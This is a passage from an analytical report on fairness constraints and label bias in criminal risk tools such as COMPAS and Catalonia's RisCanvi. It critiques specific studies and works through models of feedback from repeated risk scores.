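The repair works largely because the two groups are assumed to have equal base rates. If the recruiter in the 10,000-applicant example had made no mistakes, only 660 of group B's 1,500 strong applicants would be qualified. The records would be exactly the same, so the constrained learner would still accept all 1,500. But 840 of them would now be unqualified, and the unconstrained rule would make 180 fewer errors than the constrained one.

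In a court, "qualified" would mean "will not reoffend". Police may have wrongly arrested 540 of the 1,500 people in group B with promising records, or those 540 people may have committed new offenses. In the first case, a court that imposes equal opportunity corrects an injustice, but in the second, it releases 840 people who will reoffend. No analysis of the file can show which explanation is true. A court that imposes the constraint assumes that the groups are equal, and the constraint provides no way to test that assumption.

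The groups' true base rates can also differ when some labels are wrong. If the best classifier accepts 50% of group A and 30% of group B, with a 20% error rate in each, its true positive rates are 80% and 63%. It violates equal opportunity even on perfect data, so training under that constraint rules it out.

Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal base rates may not be realistic in every setting, but they defend the assumption by citing offenses that different groups commit at similar rates and for which police arrest them at very different rates. The drug-use surveys discussed earlier give the assumption some support for drug offenses, but the victim surveys make it hard to defend for violent crime. Even for drugs, the theorem requires equal rates among the people in the court file, not the general public. If police arrest Black marijuana users more readily, the Black people in the file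 may include more occasional users, and their true rate of reoffending could be lower than that of the white people in the file.

A more transparent approach is to state the assumed error. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) describes a method in which analysts write down how they think the true labels turned into the recorded ones, and the model then tries to predict the true labels. The result still depends on whether that account is correct, but critics can see and dispute it.

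### Tests on data with known errors

Researchers can check a repair directly when they have the true labels as well as the faulty ones. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) describes software that generates artificial data, adds a chosen bias to the training set and compares the resulting predictions with the original labels. The researchers tested a related result from Blum and Stangl that equalized odds can recover the best classifier when qualified members of group B are missing from the data but the labels are accurate.

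The repair needed considerable training data, even with a simple regression model. With smaller datasets and little to moderate bias, the constrained model came no closer to the best classifier than the unconstrained one. Akpinar and colleagues also point out that equalized odds provably cannot recover the best classifier when base rates differ or one group's labels are noisier, because the best classifier then violates the constraint.

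Results on real data are more encouraging. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark for comparing fairness methods, includes a dataset on school performance with both biased and unbiased labels. The researchers trained models on the biased labels and found that fairer models were less accurate when measured against those labels, as expected, but more accurate when measured against the unbiased ones. The methods that seemed to offer the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so an analyst who had only the biased labels would have chosen a poor method.

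Using two credit datasets and a census dataset on income with errors added, Liao and Naghizadeh also found cases where a constraint raised a lender's or employer's expected payoff. But they warn that applying a constraint without considering the type of error can worsen the unfairness and cost money. None of these experiments used criminal records.

### The COMPAS experiment

In an article first published in the *Indiana Law Journal* in June 2025, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that rearrest is a biased measure of reoffending, so a constraint that makes a model worse at predicting rearrest does not necessarily make it worse at predicting crime.

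One study first estimated the effect of race on COMPAS scores using three methods. The first gives more weight to people whose characteristics are underrepresented in their racial group, the second compares Black defendants with similar defendants of other races, and the third, a causal forest, repeatedly splits the data into groups of similar people. The study reports that Black defendants received scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise comparable people.

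It is doubtful that those people were comparable. According to the article, the analysis controls for criminal history, but the appendix lists only sex, year of birth, marital status, legal and custody status, and screening agency as variables. If Black defendants in Broward County had more prior arrests, these methods would attribute the resulting difference in scores to race. ProPublica's regression did adjust for criminal history, and a gap remained. The file also mixes scores for missed court dates, recidivism and violence in nearly equal numbers.

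Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then tested whether a model makes the bias worse. They report a disparate impact ratio of 0.48 in the data and 0.38 in the predictions of a logistic regression trained on it. This ratio compares how often two groups receive an outcome, and a ratio of 1 would mean equal treatment. They describe it as the rate of high-risk classification for Black people divided by the rate for everyone else. According to a footnote, however, Black people were 2.07 and 2.66 times as likely to be classified as high risk, so the ratios should be above 1 and the printed ones are inverted. This also undermines the article's comparison with the "80% rule", a common legal benchmark, because that rule compares rates of favorable outcomes, such as low-risk classifications.

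The file that the article calls COMPAS's training data contains scores that COMPAS gave people in Broward County years after its developers built it. The file does not record whether anyone reoffended, so the regression learned to imitate COMPAS's ratings. The fall from 0.48 to 0.38 shows that this imitation had a larger racial gap than COMPAS itself, not that COMPAS enlarged a gap in arrest records.

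We should expect some exaggeration of this kind from any model that picks the more likely of two labels. If COMPAS rated 55% of people with one profile as high risk and 45% of people with another, a model imitating COMPAS would rate everyone with the first profile as high risk and no one with the second. The article also attributes 20.58% of the final bias to the model, but that figure is the increase relative to the gap in the data. As a share of the final gap, the increase is 17%.

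### Parity by flagging almost nobody

For the main test, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai compared a model constrained to satisfy demographic parity with an unconstrained one. They took outcomes from ProPublica's two-year follow-up file, after correcting the error that Barenstein had found. They report counts of true and false positives but use "positive" in two senses. In the section on disparate impact, it means high risk, but in the conclusion, a false positive is a high-risk person whom the model wrongly rated as low risk.

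The base rates show that "positive" means low risk in these counts. With that meaning, 42% of Black defendants and 29% of others had a new arrest, close to Barenstein's corrected figures of 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants. If "positive" meant high risk, the rates would be 58% and 71%, which contradicts what is known about the file. The results below for the 1,244 people in the comparison use the low-risk meaning.

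| | Black, unconstrained | Black, demographic parity | Others, unconstrained | Others, demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 218 of 621 | 14 of 621 | 82 of 623 | 9 of 623 |
| Not flagged, among people with a new arrest | 107 of 262 | 250 of 262 | 124 of 179 | 171 of 179 |
| Flagged, among people with no new arrest | 63 of 359 | 2 of 359 | 27 of 444 | 1 of 444 |

The constrained model reached parity by flagging 23 of 1,244 people. It missed 95% of the people who were later arrested. Its predictions matched the arrest records 65.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the unconstrained model and 64.5% for a rule that rates everybody as low risk. A court could get almost the same result without a risk tool. That may be a defensible policy, but reaching parity this way is not evidence that the constraint corrected the labels.

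*Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes a similar outcome in a system that warns college advisers about struggling students. Enforcing equal opportunity by gender raised the share of struggling students whom the system marked as "on track" from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. The groups became more equal on the chosen measure because the system flagged fewer of the students who needed help.

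The second constraint in the COMPAS experiment, equalized odds, better supports the claim that fairness can be achieved with little loss of accuracy. The constrained model flagged 219 people, compared with 431 for the unconstrained model, and its accuracy fell only from 76.5% to 75.9%. It wrongly flagged 39 people instead of 141, but it missed 261 people with a new arrest instead of 151. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a court weighs a needless detention against a missed offense. The model also did not achieve equalized odds on the arrest records. It flagged 49% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest, but only 28% of the other defendants who had one.

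The experiment cannot test the article's central claim, because neither outcome measures reoffending. One is COMPAS's rating, and the other is rearrest, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai consider biased. They infer that the constraint improves predictions of actual crime because it shifts the predictions in the direction opposite to the presumed bias. They accept that the constraint could overcorrect, but argue that it does not reduce public safety if the correction is no larger than the bias in the arrests.

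The direction of the correction also depends on the type of error in the labels. Much of the article's evidence indicates that police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same offense. This bias leaves more offenses by white people undetected, so correcting for it would mean flagging more white defendants. The model with demographic parity instead flagged almost nobody. It left unflagged 250 Black defendants who had a new arrest. Rating them as low risk would be correct only if police had arrested almost all of them for things they did not do.

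## RisCanvi in Catalonia and other attempts to improve the prediction

A fairness constraint works with the labels and features a model already has. Researchers who distrust them can try to replace them. Catalonia, in Spain, is a useful case because its prisons use RisCanvi, a risk tool that predicts return to prison rather than arrest.

### How RisCanvi works

The Catalan justice department introduced RisCanvi in 2009. About 750 people use it every day, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. Catalonia's 13 prisons held 9,583 people in September 2026, according to Castaño's *El número de presos en Catalunya crece casi un 25%* (2026).

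RisCanvi scores five risks: self-directed violence, violence inside prison, breaking the terms of a sentence, reoffending of any kind and violent reoffending. Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit for the department, explains that staff usually begin with a short version, which checks 10 factors and rates each risk as high or low. If any risk is high, they complete the full version, which checks 43 factors and rates each risk as low, medium or high.

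Twenty of RisCanvi's 43 factors are fixed, such as age at first offense, while the rest can change, such as drug use, education and lack of money. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) describes how social workers, psychologists and lawyers in the prisons use the ratings when they evaluate a prisoner. Judges consider these evaluations in parole decisions, and prisons use them to plan rehabilitation and decide how strictly to confine the prisoner. Staff can overrule the tool, but AlgorithmWatch reports that they agree with it in the great majority of cases. Singh and Castillo also mention cases in which staff lowered a high rating and gave their reasons, but prosecutors still cited the original score to oppose parole.

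A person is labeled a reoffender if he commits a new offense within five years of release and returns to prison for it. This is hard to determine, because courts are slow and a person may return to prison for something he did before his first sentence. Officials used to apply the legal rules by hand, so the tool's training data were small and often out of date. Singh and Castillo turned the rules into an algorithm, which exactly reproduced the official labels for releases from 2010 to 2015. They then used it to label 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019, a dataset 17 times as large as the one used to train the current tool.

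RisCanvi missed 84% of the people released in 2019 who returned to prison. The justice department told the newspaper Ara that the tool's level of success is between 75% and 80%, but a tool can be accurate overall even if it finds few reoffenders. Singh and Castillo put RisCanvi's accuracy at 71.5%, but 71% of the people in their test did not return, so a tool that flagged nobody would have been about as accurate.

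### Seventy-eight models and a lowest-risk policy

Singh and Castillo built simple points systems with whole-number weights, using the same 43 factors. They required every weight to be zero or positive, so that progress such as overcoming a drug problem could never raise a score. They then looked for other models with error within one percentage point of the best they had found, and kept those with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

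The search produced 78 models, and more may exist, because it isn't feasible to list every combination of weights. On average, two of the models gave the same prediction for 91% of people released in 2019. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people, and most of the rest were close to the cut-off.

The models agreed much more often than their error rates guarantee. Suppose 27 of the 78 models were wrong about each person, which is an error rate of 35%. Then 27 × 51 = 1,377 of the 3,003 pairs of models would disagree about that person, and average agreement would be only 54%. Singh and Castillo prove that agreement is lowest when errors are spread evenly like this. The models agreed more often than this because they tended to be wrong about the same people, even though their weights differed considerably.

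For about three people in ten, the prediction can depend on which of several equally defensible models the department adopts. Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score that any of the models assigns. This policy flags a person only if all 78 models would. They base it on the legal principle of *favor rei*, which resolves doubt in favor of the accused. The table compares the policy with RisCanvi and with a single points model built without the fairness search.

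| People released in 2019 | RisCanvi | Single points model | Lowest of 78 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5% | 43% | 28% |
| False negative rate | 84% | 17% | 31% |
| Accuracy | 72% | 65% | 71% |
| Largest gap between groups, false positive rate | 7.5 points | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Largest gap between groups, false negative rate | 15.0 points | 5.9 points | 5.9 points |

The lowest-risk policy is more lenient than the other new models but less lenient than RisCanvi. Of every 1,000 people released, about 290 return to prison. RisCanvi wrongly flags 37 of the other 710 and misses 245 of the 290. The lowest-risk policy wrongly flags 197 and misses 90. If the department adopted the policy with these cut-offs, about five times as many people would wrongly get a high-risk flag.

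This comparison also understates how well RisCanvi can predict reoffending, because RisCanvi's cut-offs keep false positives low. In Dribia's audit of people released in 2015, the short version identified 60% of those who reoffended, with a false positive rate of 31% for general reoffending. The lowest-risk policy identified 69%, with a false positive rate of 28%. The comparison is rough because the years differ, but it suggests that the new data and models bring a moderate improvement and that much of the remaining difference comes from moving the cut-off.

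Choosing the lowest score also works partly because the training data lack recent non-recidivists. Nobody released from 2015 to 2018 could count as a non-recidivist before the 2019 test year, since five years had not passed, but people who had already returned to prison did count as recidivists. This raised the base rate to about 55% in the training data, compared with 29% in the test data. Singh and Castillo acknowledge this effect and add that any tool trained on up-to-date records will have the same problem.

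### Group differences that remain in Catalonia

The gaps in error rates are smaller than RisCanvi's, but the half-point gap in false positive rates is probably partly due to chance. Women are 4% of releases, so the test probably included about 70 of them, too few to measure such a small difference reliably. On the training data, the same policy had a gap of 14 points.

The recorded base rates do not change. In the full dataset, 50% of people under 30 returned to prison, compared with 36% of older people. The rate was 47% for women and 38% for men, and 42% for foreigners and 37% for Spanish nationals. When base rates differ, equal error rates lead to unequal predictive values, as in Broward County. If the policy's error rates were the same for every age group, 71% of flagged people under 30 would return to prison, compared with 58% of flagged older people.

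The search for fairer models also cannot show whether those base rates are accurate. In Crític's interview *Gemma Ubasart* (2026), a former Catalan justice minister says that foreigners are imprisoned more easily for smaller offenses. If foreigners and nationals reoffended equally often, but courts were 14% more likely to imprison a foreigner for the same conduct, that alone would produce the recorded gap between 42% and 37%, and all 78 models would learn it as a difference in risk.

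### What each label filters out and adds

Singh and Castillo prefer their label to rearrest because a conviction has passed through due process and because arrest rates often differ between groups. However, each later stage of a criminal case removes some errors but also adds decisions by officials.

| Label | What it filters out | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Any arrest | Only offenses that police do not detect or act on | Choices about where to patrol and whom to stop, and arrests of innocent people |
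| Arrest for a violent offense | Drug and public-order arrests, where police have the most discretion | Differences in how often police solve violent crimes, by place and type of crime |
| Conviction | Arrests that prosecutors drop or courts reject | Charging decisions, plea bargains, and unequal access to a good lawyer |
| Return to prison | Offenses that lead to a fine or a community sentence | Judges' choices about whom to imprison, and for which offenses |

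Suppose 400 of every 1,000 people reoffend in each of two groups. Police arrest half of them, and courts convict 80% of those arrested, so both groups have a rearrest rate of 20% and a reconviction rate of 16%. If judges then imprison 50% of the convicted people in one group and 70% in the other, the rates of return to prison will be 8% and 11.2%. Return to prison is then the only biased label of the three, although it comes last in the process. If the police were biased and the judges were not, all three labels would have the same relative gap, because courts can convict only people the police have arrested.

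Using a label recorded at a later stage than arrest mainly helps to exclude wrongful or trivial arrests. It doesn't correct for undetected offenses. The Catalan label also isn't limited to proven offenses, since it counts people whom a court has detained before trial, according to the published outline of the labeling rules.

Catalan researchers also use broader definitions of recidivism. Dribia describes one that also counts community sentences and another that counts any new court case. Comparing base rates under several definitions would help show where a bias arises. If foreigners and nationals had equal rates of new court cases but different rates of return to prison, the gap would have arisen in the courts or from differences in the seriousness of the offenses.

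Splitting a label by type of offense can also help. California's parole tool predicts felony arrests within three years and sorts high-risk people into drug, property and violence categories, according to a regulation quoted in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025). Label bias can have opposite directions for drug and robbery arrests, so parole officers have some idea of how far to trust a score if they know which type of offense it refers to.

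### When to drop a feature

If no better label is available, an analyst can change the features. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when the label is biased, a feature that helps to predict arrests may make predictions of crime worse. The usual advice to include every feature that improves the prediction can therefore fail.

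Suppose two men have three prior arrests each, and police arrest people for 75% of offenses in the first man's neighborhood and 50% in the second man's. Three arrests correspond on average to four offenses in the first neighborhood and six in the second, so the first man has probably offended less. If each man's expected number of future offenses is one plus a tenth of his past offenses, the first man can expect 1.4 offenses and 1.05 arrests, and the second can expect 1.6 offenses and 0.8 arrests. A model that includes the neighborhood will correctly predict more arrests for the first man and so rate him as the greater risk, although he is likely to commit fewer crimes. A model that uses only prior arrests will rate the two men as equal, which is closer to the truth.

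As a general rule, an analyst should drop a feature if, among people who are alike on the other features, its correlation with the proxy (arrest) has the opposite sign from its correlation with the true outcome (crime). Dropping it provably lowers the average squared error for the true outcome, provided the prediction is linear in that feature. If the label differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the features, the usual advice to include more information holds.

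Zanger-Tishler and colleagues work through the neighborhood case with five variables, each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Z is the level of policing in a neighborhood, B₀ and B₁ are past and future criminal behavior, and A₀ and A₁ are past and future arrests:

B₀ = βZ + u₀ and B₁ = βZ + u₁

A₀ = αZ + γB₀ + e₀ and A₁ = αZ + γB₁ + e₁

Here α is the effect of policing on arrests, γ is the effect of behavior on arrests, and β is the relationship between neighborhood and behavior. The u terms are individual differences in behavior, with covariance δ between past and future, and the e terms are random noise. For any outcome Y, the covariance with neighborhood among people with the same past arrests is

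Cov(Y, Z given A₀) = Cov(Y, Z) − Cov(Y, A₀) × Cov(Z, A₀)

Set α, γ and δ to 0.4, as in the paper, and let β be zero, so that neighborhood has no relationship with behavior. Then

- for future arrests: 0.4 − 0.224 × 0.4 = 0.31
- for future behavior: 0 − 0.16 × 0.4 = −0.064

The two numbers have opposite signs, so the analyst should leave the neighborhood out. The second number is negative because the same arrest record represents fewer crimes where policing is heavier, which is also why the first man in the example had probably offended less.

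The rule is stricter than it needs to be. In this model, including the neighborhood increases the error whenever its covariance with behavior is less than half its covariance with arrests, because a weight more than twice the correct size causes more error than a weight of zero. With the numbers above, the signs are opposite only while β is below about 0.09, but dropping the neighborhood improves predictions of crime until β reaches about 0.38.

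### Testing the rule on arrest and health data

An analyst can calculate the correlation with arrests but not with crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the rule on 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county. One model used age and number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a police district with unusually many arrests. Since nobody knew who had reoffended, the researchers simulated new offenses under a range of assumptions.

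The simpler model predicted the simulated crimes better if people from high-arrest districts were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record. The fuller model was better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The data cannot show which assumption is true. A district may have many arrests because it has many police officers or because it has more crime, and only the first is a reason to drop the feature.

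The researchers had stronger evidence from health care, where hospitals often use predicted medical costs to find patients who need extra help. White patients tend to have higher medical costs than equally sick Black patients because they have better access to care. The researchers trained one model on 150 features, including past costs and demographics, and another on 128 features that described only current health. Both models learned to predict costs, but the researchers tested whether they identified patients who had at least three chronic diseases the next year. The smaller model selected more patients with high needs and more Black patients, regardless of how many places the program had. The data were a synthetic version of real patient records, created to protect privacy.

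In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) object that the 2024 paper offers no practical way to choose which features to remove. They propose that experts decide in advance which features are relevant to the outcome. They tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's program, after adding a known bias against women to the admissions scores. A standard text model could identify an applicant's gender almost perfectly without being given it, and so learned the bias. Isley and colleagues found that models limited to expert criteria, such as coursework and work experience, reduced the disparities and selected better applicants.

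This approach is harder to apply in a prison. Experts helped choose RisCanvi's 43 factors, which include lack of money, criminal history in the family and membership in a "social risk group". Each could plausibly make someone more likely to offend, and each could also make police or judges treat the person more harshly. An expert can judge that a factor is relevant to crime without knowing how much of its statistical weight comes from offending rather than from harsher treatment.

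### Does COMPAS measure more than youth and race?

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a check that does not require the true outcome. A measure has discriminant validity if it does not simply capture something it was not intended to measure. For a risk score, the test is whether the score predicts an acceptable outcome, such as rearrest, better than it predicts an unacceptable one, such as being Black.

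Coston fits a separate curve for each outcome to convert the score into a probability. She then calculates how far each person's probabilities were from their actual outcomes, and tests whether the errors were smaller for rearrest. A score passes only if there is strong evidence that they were. Failing is inconclusive, because the score may be invalid or the sample may be too small.

COMPAS did not pass Coston's test of whether the score predicted rearrest within two years better than it predicted age or race. For being under 25, the p-value was close to 1, so there was no sign that the score predicted rearrest better. For race, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the threshold of 0.025 required because she ran two tests. The score ranked a rearrested person above someone who was not rearrested 70% of the time, a person under 25 above an older one 69% of the time, and a Black defendant above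 a defendant of another race 68% of the time.

The result for age is weaker than it appears from the p-value, because rare outcomes are easier to predict in this test. Judging by Coston's figures, about 21% of the defendants were under 25, while about 45% were rearrested. A score that gave everybody the same number would have an average squared error of 0.17 for age and 0.25 for rearrest, so it would appear to predict age better despite containing no information about age. Fitting a separate curve for each outcome does not remove this advantage. The race comparison is less affected, since about half of the defendants were Black.

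The ranking figures avoid this problem, and they suggest that COMPAS scores are closely tied to age and race. That alone would not make the scores wrong. Young people in Catalonia return to prison more often than older people, and an accurate score would reflect any real difference of this kind. Coston expects some correlation even in a valid model. She also warns that a score could pass without measuring crime, because rearrest is a doubtful measure of it. If police arrested people mostly because of where they lived, a score could pass easily by predicting those arrests.

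### Accurate measurement and real differences in risk

The methods in this section correct mismeasurement only as far as information from outside the file allows. Catalan officials knew which returns to prison were for old offenses, so they could remove those errors completely. The health researchers had a measure of illness as well as cost. For crime, the nearest equivalents are surveys of victims and offenders, but these rarely identify the individuals in a court file. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample and using it to choose features, even if the sample is too small to train a model. A court could try this with confidential interviews after release, although some people would conceal their offenses.

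Even a perfect label would leave part of the gap in Catalonia if the groups really reoffend at different rates. Dropping a feature might hide such a difference, and choosing the lowest of 78 scores might put more people below the cut-off. Neither change would make a man who leaves prison with a drug problem and no money less likely to reoffend.

A model that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend does not identify what help would reduce his risk. RisCanvi may show that people without money return to prison more often, but this doesn't show that giving them money would keep them out. Singh and Castillo conclude that RisCanvi should not drive rehabilitation programs. They recommend separate models to identify which kinds of help are most likely to reduce reoffending.

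## Repeated risk scores: how one decision affects the next

Officials use a risk score to help decide what happens to a person, and their decision can change his next score. Suppose police arrest two 30-year-old men on the same felony charge. Neither has a record, so both get the same PSA score. A judge releases one of them, and the prosecutor later drops his case. The other cannot pay bail, so he stays in jail, loses his job and pleads guilty in exchange for a short sentence. If police arrest both men again two years later, the second man's score will include points for a felony conviction and a sentence to incarceration. Having no job may also make him more likely to reoffend.

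Detention seems to have some of these effects. In *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016) found that it makes conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants plead guilty. They found weaker evidence that it reduces formal employment. According to an article in Inquest, a criminal justice magazine, people held even briefly are also more likely to lose their housing.

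The usual tests of a risk score do not account for any of this. Laufer (2020), in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, describes the standard method, one-shot evaluation, which follows a group of released people for a year or two and checks whether those with higher scores had more rearrests. For example, a 2008 study of COMPAS and another tool followed 975 people in New Jersey for 12 months. This method could show that the second man's new score is accurate, but not that the first bail decision helped produce it. Tests of equalized odds and predictive parity have the same limit.

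### Laufer's urn model

Laufer models a person who goes through a series of risk assessments, each of which classifies him as high risk or low risk. Let pᵢ be the probability that assessment i classifies him as high risk, and let Xᵢ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Each new probability is a weighted average of the previous probability and the previous result:

pᵢ = pᵢ₋₁ × i/(i + 1) + Xᵢ₋₁ × 1/(i + 1)

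The weight on the latest result shrinks as the person's history grows, so early classifications matter most. Starting from p₁ = 1/2, the first few steps are:

1. After one high-risk result, p₂ = 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. After one low-risk result, p₂ = 1/3.
2. After two high-risk results, p₃ = 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/4 = 3/4. After one of each, in either order, p₃ = 1/2.
3. After three high-risk results, p₄ = 3/4 × 4/5 + 1/5 = 4/5.

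Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. An urn holds one blue ball and one red ball. Someone draws a ball at random, then returns it along with another ball of the same color. If blue stands for high risk, three blue draws in a row leave four blue balls out of five, which matches p₄ = 4/5.

The table compares the urn with a process that has no feedback, where each assessment is a fresh coin toss.

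| High-risk results in three assessments | Share of people, urn | Share of people, coin tosses | Chance of a high-risk result next time, urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 1 | 25% | 37.5% | 40% |
| 2 | 25% | 37.5% | 60% |
| 3 | 25% | 12.5% | 80% |

Everyone starts at 50%, so these differences come only from luck and feedback. Twice as many people get an unbroken run of high-risk results with the urn as with the coin tosses.

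Laufer varies the strength of the feedback by changing k, the number of balls added after each draw, which can be a fraction. One high-risk result raises the probability of another from 50% to 52% when k is 0.1, and to 92% when k is 10. In simulations of 30 defendants over 15 assessments, the defendants' probabilities stayed fairly close to 50% with the weak feedback and mostly moved toward 0 or 100% with the strong feedback. A known theorem shows that, in the long run, about 93% of people end up between 30% and 70% when k is 0.1, and about 81% end up below 10% or above 90% when k is 10.

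Laufer calls these results purely theoretical, and nobody has measured k in a real court. The model also uses one number for both the chance of a high-risk classification and the person's actual propensity for crime. A conviction that adds a point to a PSA score raises that chance, but not necessarily the propensity.

### Whether a small bias grows

Laufer's 2020 paper states that even an undetectable bias can grow over repeated decisions into visible differences between groups. Its simulations do not test this, because all defendants start at 50% and follow the same rule. Laufer's 2019 Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Compounding Injustice*, shows that the basic urn model would not produce such growth.

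If a person's current probability is p, the expected result of his next assessment is also p. His new probability is a weighted average of p and that result, so on average it stays at p. Suppose Black defendants start at 60% and white defendants at 50%. After any number of assessments, the group averages will still be 60% and 50%, although feedback will have spread people out within each group.

To make the gap grow, Laufer adds a race term to every assessment:

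pᵢ = γpᵢ₋₁ + ρR + (1 − γ − ρ)Xᵢ₋₁

Here γ is the weight on the previous probability, R is 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white defendants, and ρ is the size of the bias, which Laufer sets at 0.01. Taking averages gives

average pᵢ = (1 − ρ) × average pᵢ₋₁ + ρR

If both groups start at 50%, the gap after n updates is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. It is 1 percentage point after one update, 9.6 points after ten and about 40 after fifty. The feedback weight γ does not appear in the formula, so the strength of the feedback does not affect the average gap. The gap grows because each assessment adds a new bias to the score carried over from the last one.

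A one-shot test could easily miss a bias of this size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference around 50%, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group, which is roughly the total number PATTERN's revalidation covered. Laufer is therefore right that a tool could pass validation and still have this problem, but the model is not evidence that any real tool does. None of the tools in use takes race as an input, so the repeated bias would have to come from features correlated with race.

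A gap can also grow without a race term if the feedback works in only one direction. In the urn, high-risk results raise later risk and low-risk results lower it, and the two effects cancel out on average. Suppose instead that a flag raises a person's risk by a tenth of the distance to 100%, and the risk stays the same without a flag. A group at 20% then rises to 21.6% on average and a group at 30% rises to 32.1%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 10.5. This may be closer to how a criminal record works, because a dropped case doesn't erase an old conviction.

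In the urn model, a fairness constraint could also reduce a gap. Suppose the groups' underlying risks start at 60% and 50%, and a court flags 55% of each to satisfy demographic parity. If the flags then affect later risk as they do in the urn, the gap falls to 6.7 points after one assessment, 5 after two and 4 after three. The constraint would change the base rates themselves. Whether a real constraint could do this depends on how the decisions affect people's later risk.

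### When a constraint helps the group it is meant to help

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether a disadvantaged group is better off one step after a decision made under a fairness constraint. Their main example is bank lending, where a borrower who repays gains credit score points and one who defaults loses more. Suppose repayment adds 50 points and default subtracts 100. Borrowing then raises people's scores on average only if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. The table shows a group of 100 people.

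| Chance of repaying | People | Average change for those who borrow | Change in the group's average if the bank lends to this row and those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | +35 | +3.5 |
| 75% | 20 | +12.5 | +6.0 |
| 60% | 30 | −10 | +3.0 |
| 45% | 40 | −32.5 | −10.0 |

A bank that needs an 82% chance of repayment lends only to people in the top row. If demographic parity makes it lend to 30% of the group, the group's average score rises more than it would without the constraint. At 60%, the average rises less than it would without the constraint, and lending to everybody lowers it. Liu and colleagues use the term "outcome curve" for how the change in average score depends on the share of the group that receives loans. They prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each lead to improvement, no change or decline, depending on that share.

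If the bank's standard is stricter than the one that would be best for borrowers, unconstrained lending never lowers a group's average score. When scores within the disadvantaged group are very unequal, equal opportunity can make the bank lend less to that group than it would without the constraint. But Liu and colleagues find that constraints are more likely to help when the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, because the unconstrained bank then lends too little. This fits the earlier result that a constraint can sometimes offset biased labels.

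Release is a court's equivalent of a loan. The main model assumes that a rejected applicant's score stays the same on average, which is a poor assumption for people held in jail. Liu and colleagues allow for this by subtracting the effect of rejection from the effect of selection. If release slightly worsened a defendant's prospects and detention worsened them a lot, release would still be better for him.

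*Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of research on predictions that change outcomes, treats delayed impact as one example of this problem. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a method that constrains delayed impact directly and can be combined with the usual fairness criteria. The method requires a measure of what happened to people after an earlier model's decisions, which a file of scores and arrests may not contain.

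### Following two groups over many rounds

*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis to many rounds of decisions. In each round, an institution accepts or rejects people, and the decision affects who is qualified in the next round. In a court, "qualified" could mean that a person will not reoffend, and "accepted" could mean that a judge releases them.

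If α is the share of a group that is qualified now, the share in the next round is

g₀(1 − α) + g₁α

where g₀ is the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified and g₁ is the chance that a qualified person stays qualified. If the share settles down and both chances are constant, it settles at g₀/(1 − g₁ + g₀).

Suppose that after release, 80% of qualified people stay qualified and 40% of unqualified people become qualified, while after detention the figures are 60% and 20%. A strict judge releases 60% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people. Then g₁ = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.72 and g₀ = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.24, so the qualified share settles at 46%. A lenient judge releases 80% and 40%, respectively. The table also shows the results when the effects of release and detention are swapped.

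| Long-run share who will not reoffend | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Release helps more than detention | 46% | 54% |
| Detention helps more than release | 53% | 47% |

Zhang and colleagues call the case where acceptance helps the "leg-up" effect, and the case where it does harm the "lack of motivation" effect. They prove three main results for populations that have a single equilibrium, a pair of rates at which both groups would stay:

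- Suppose equally qualified people in the two groups have the same distribution of scores, but the groups respond differently to decisions. Demographic parity and equal opportunity then narrow the long-run gap if acceptance helps, and widen it if acceptance does harm. In the borderline case the gap stays the same. The disadvantaged group never overtakes the other.
- Suppose the groups respond alike and acceptance helps, but unqualified people in one group tend to have lower scores. If accepting a qualified person is valuable enough compared with the cost of accepting an unqualified one, equal opportunity narrows the gap. Demographic parity either narrows it or puts the other group behind.
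- Suppose the groups would have reached the same rate without a constraint, but their score distributions differ. Either constraint then creates a gap.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations that began with COMPAS data, where the decision was whether to incarcerate. They had no data on how incarceration affects later reoffending, so they tried 125 sets of assumed effects for each of four patterns. When they assumed that incarceration increases reoffending, a higher cut-off led to less recidivism in 99% of the cases that reached a stable state. When they assumed that incarceration reduces reoffending, a lower cut-off always led to less recidivism. These results mostly follow from the assumptions. The COMPAS simulations did not test fairness constraints.

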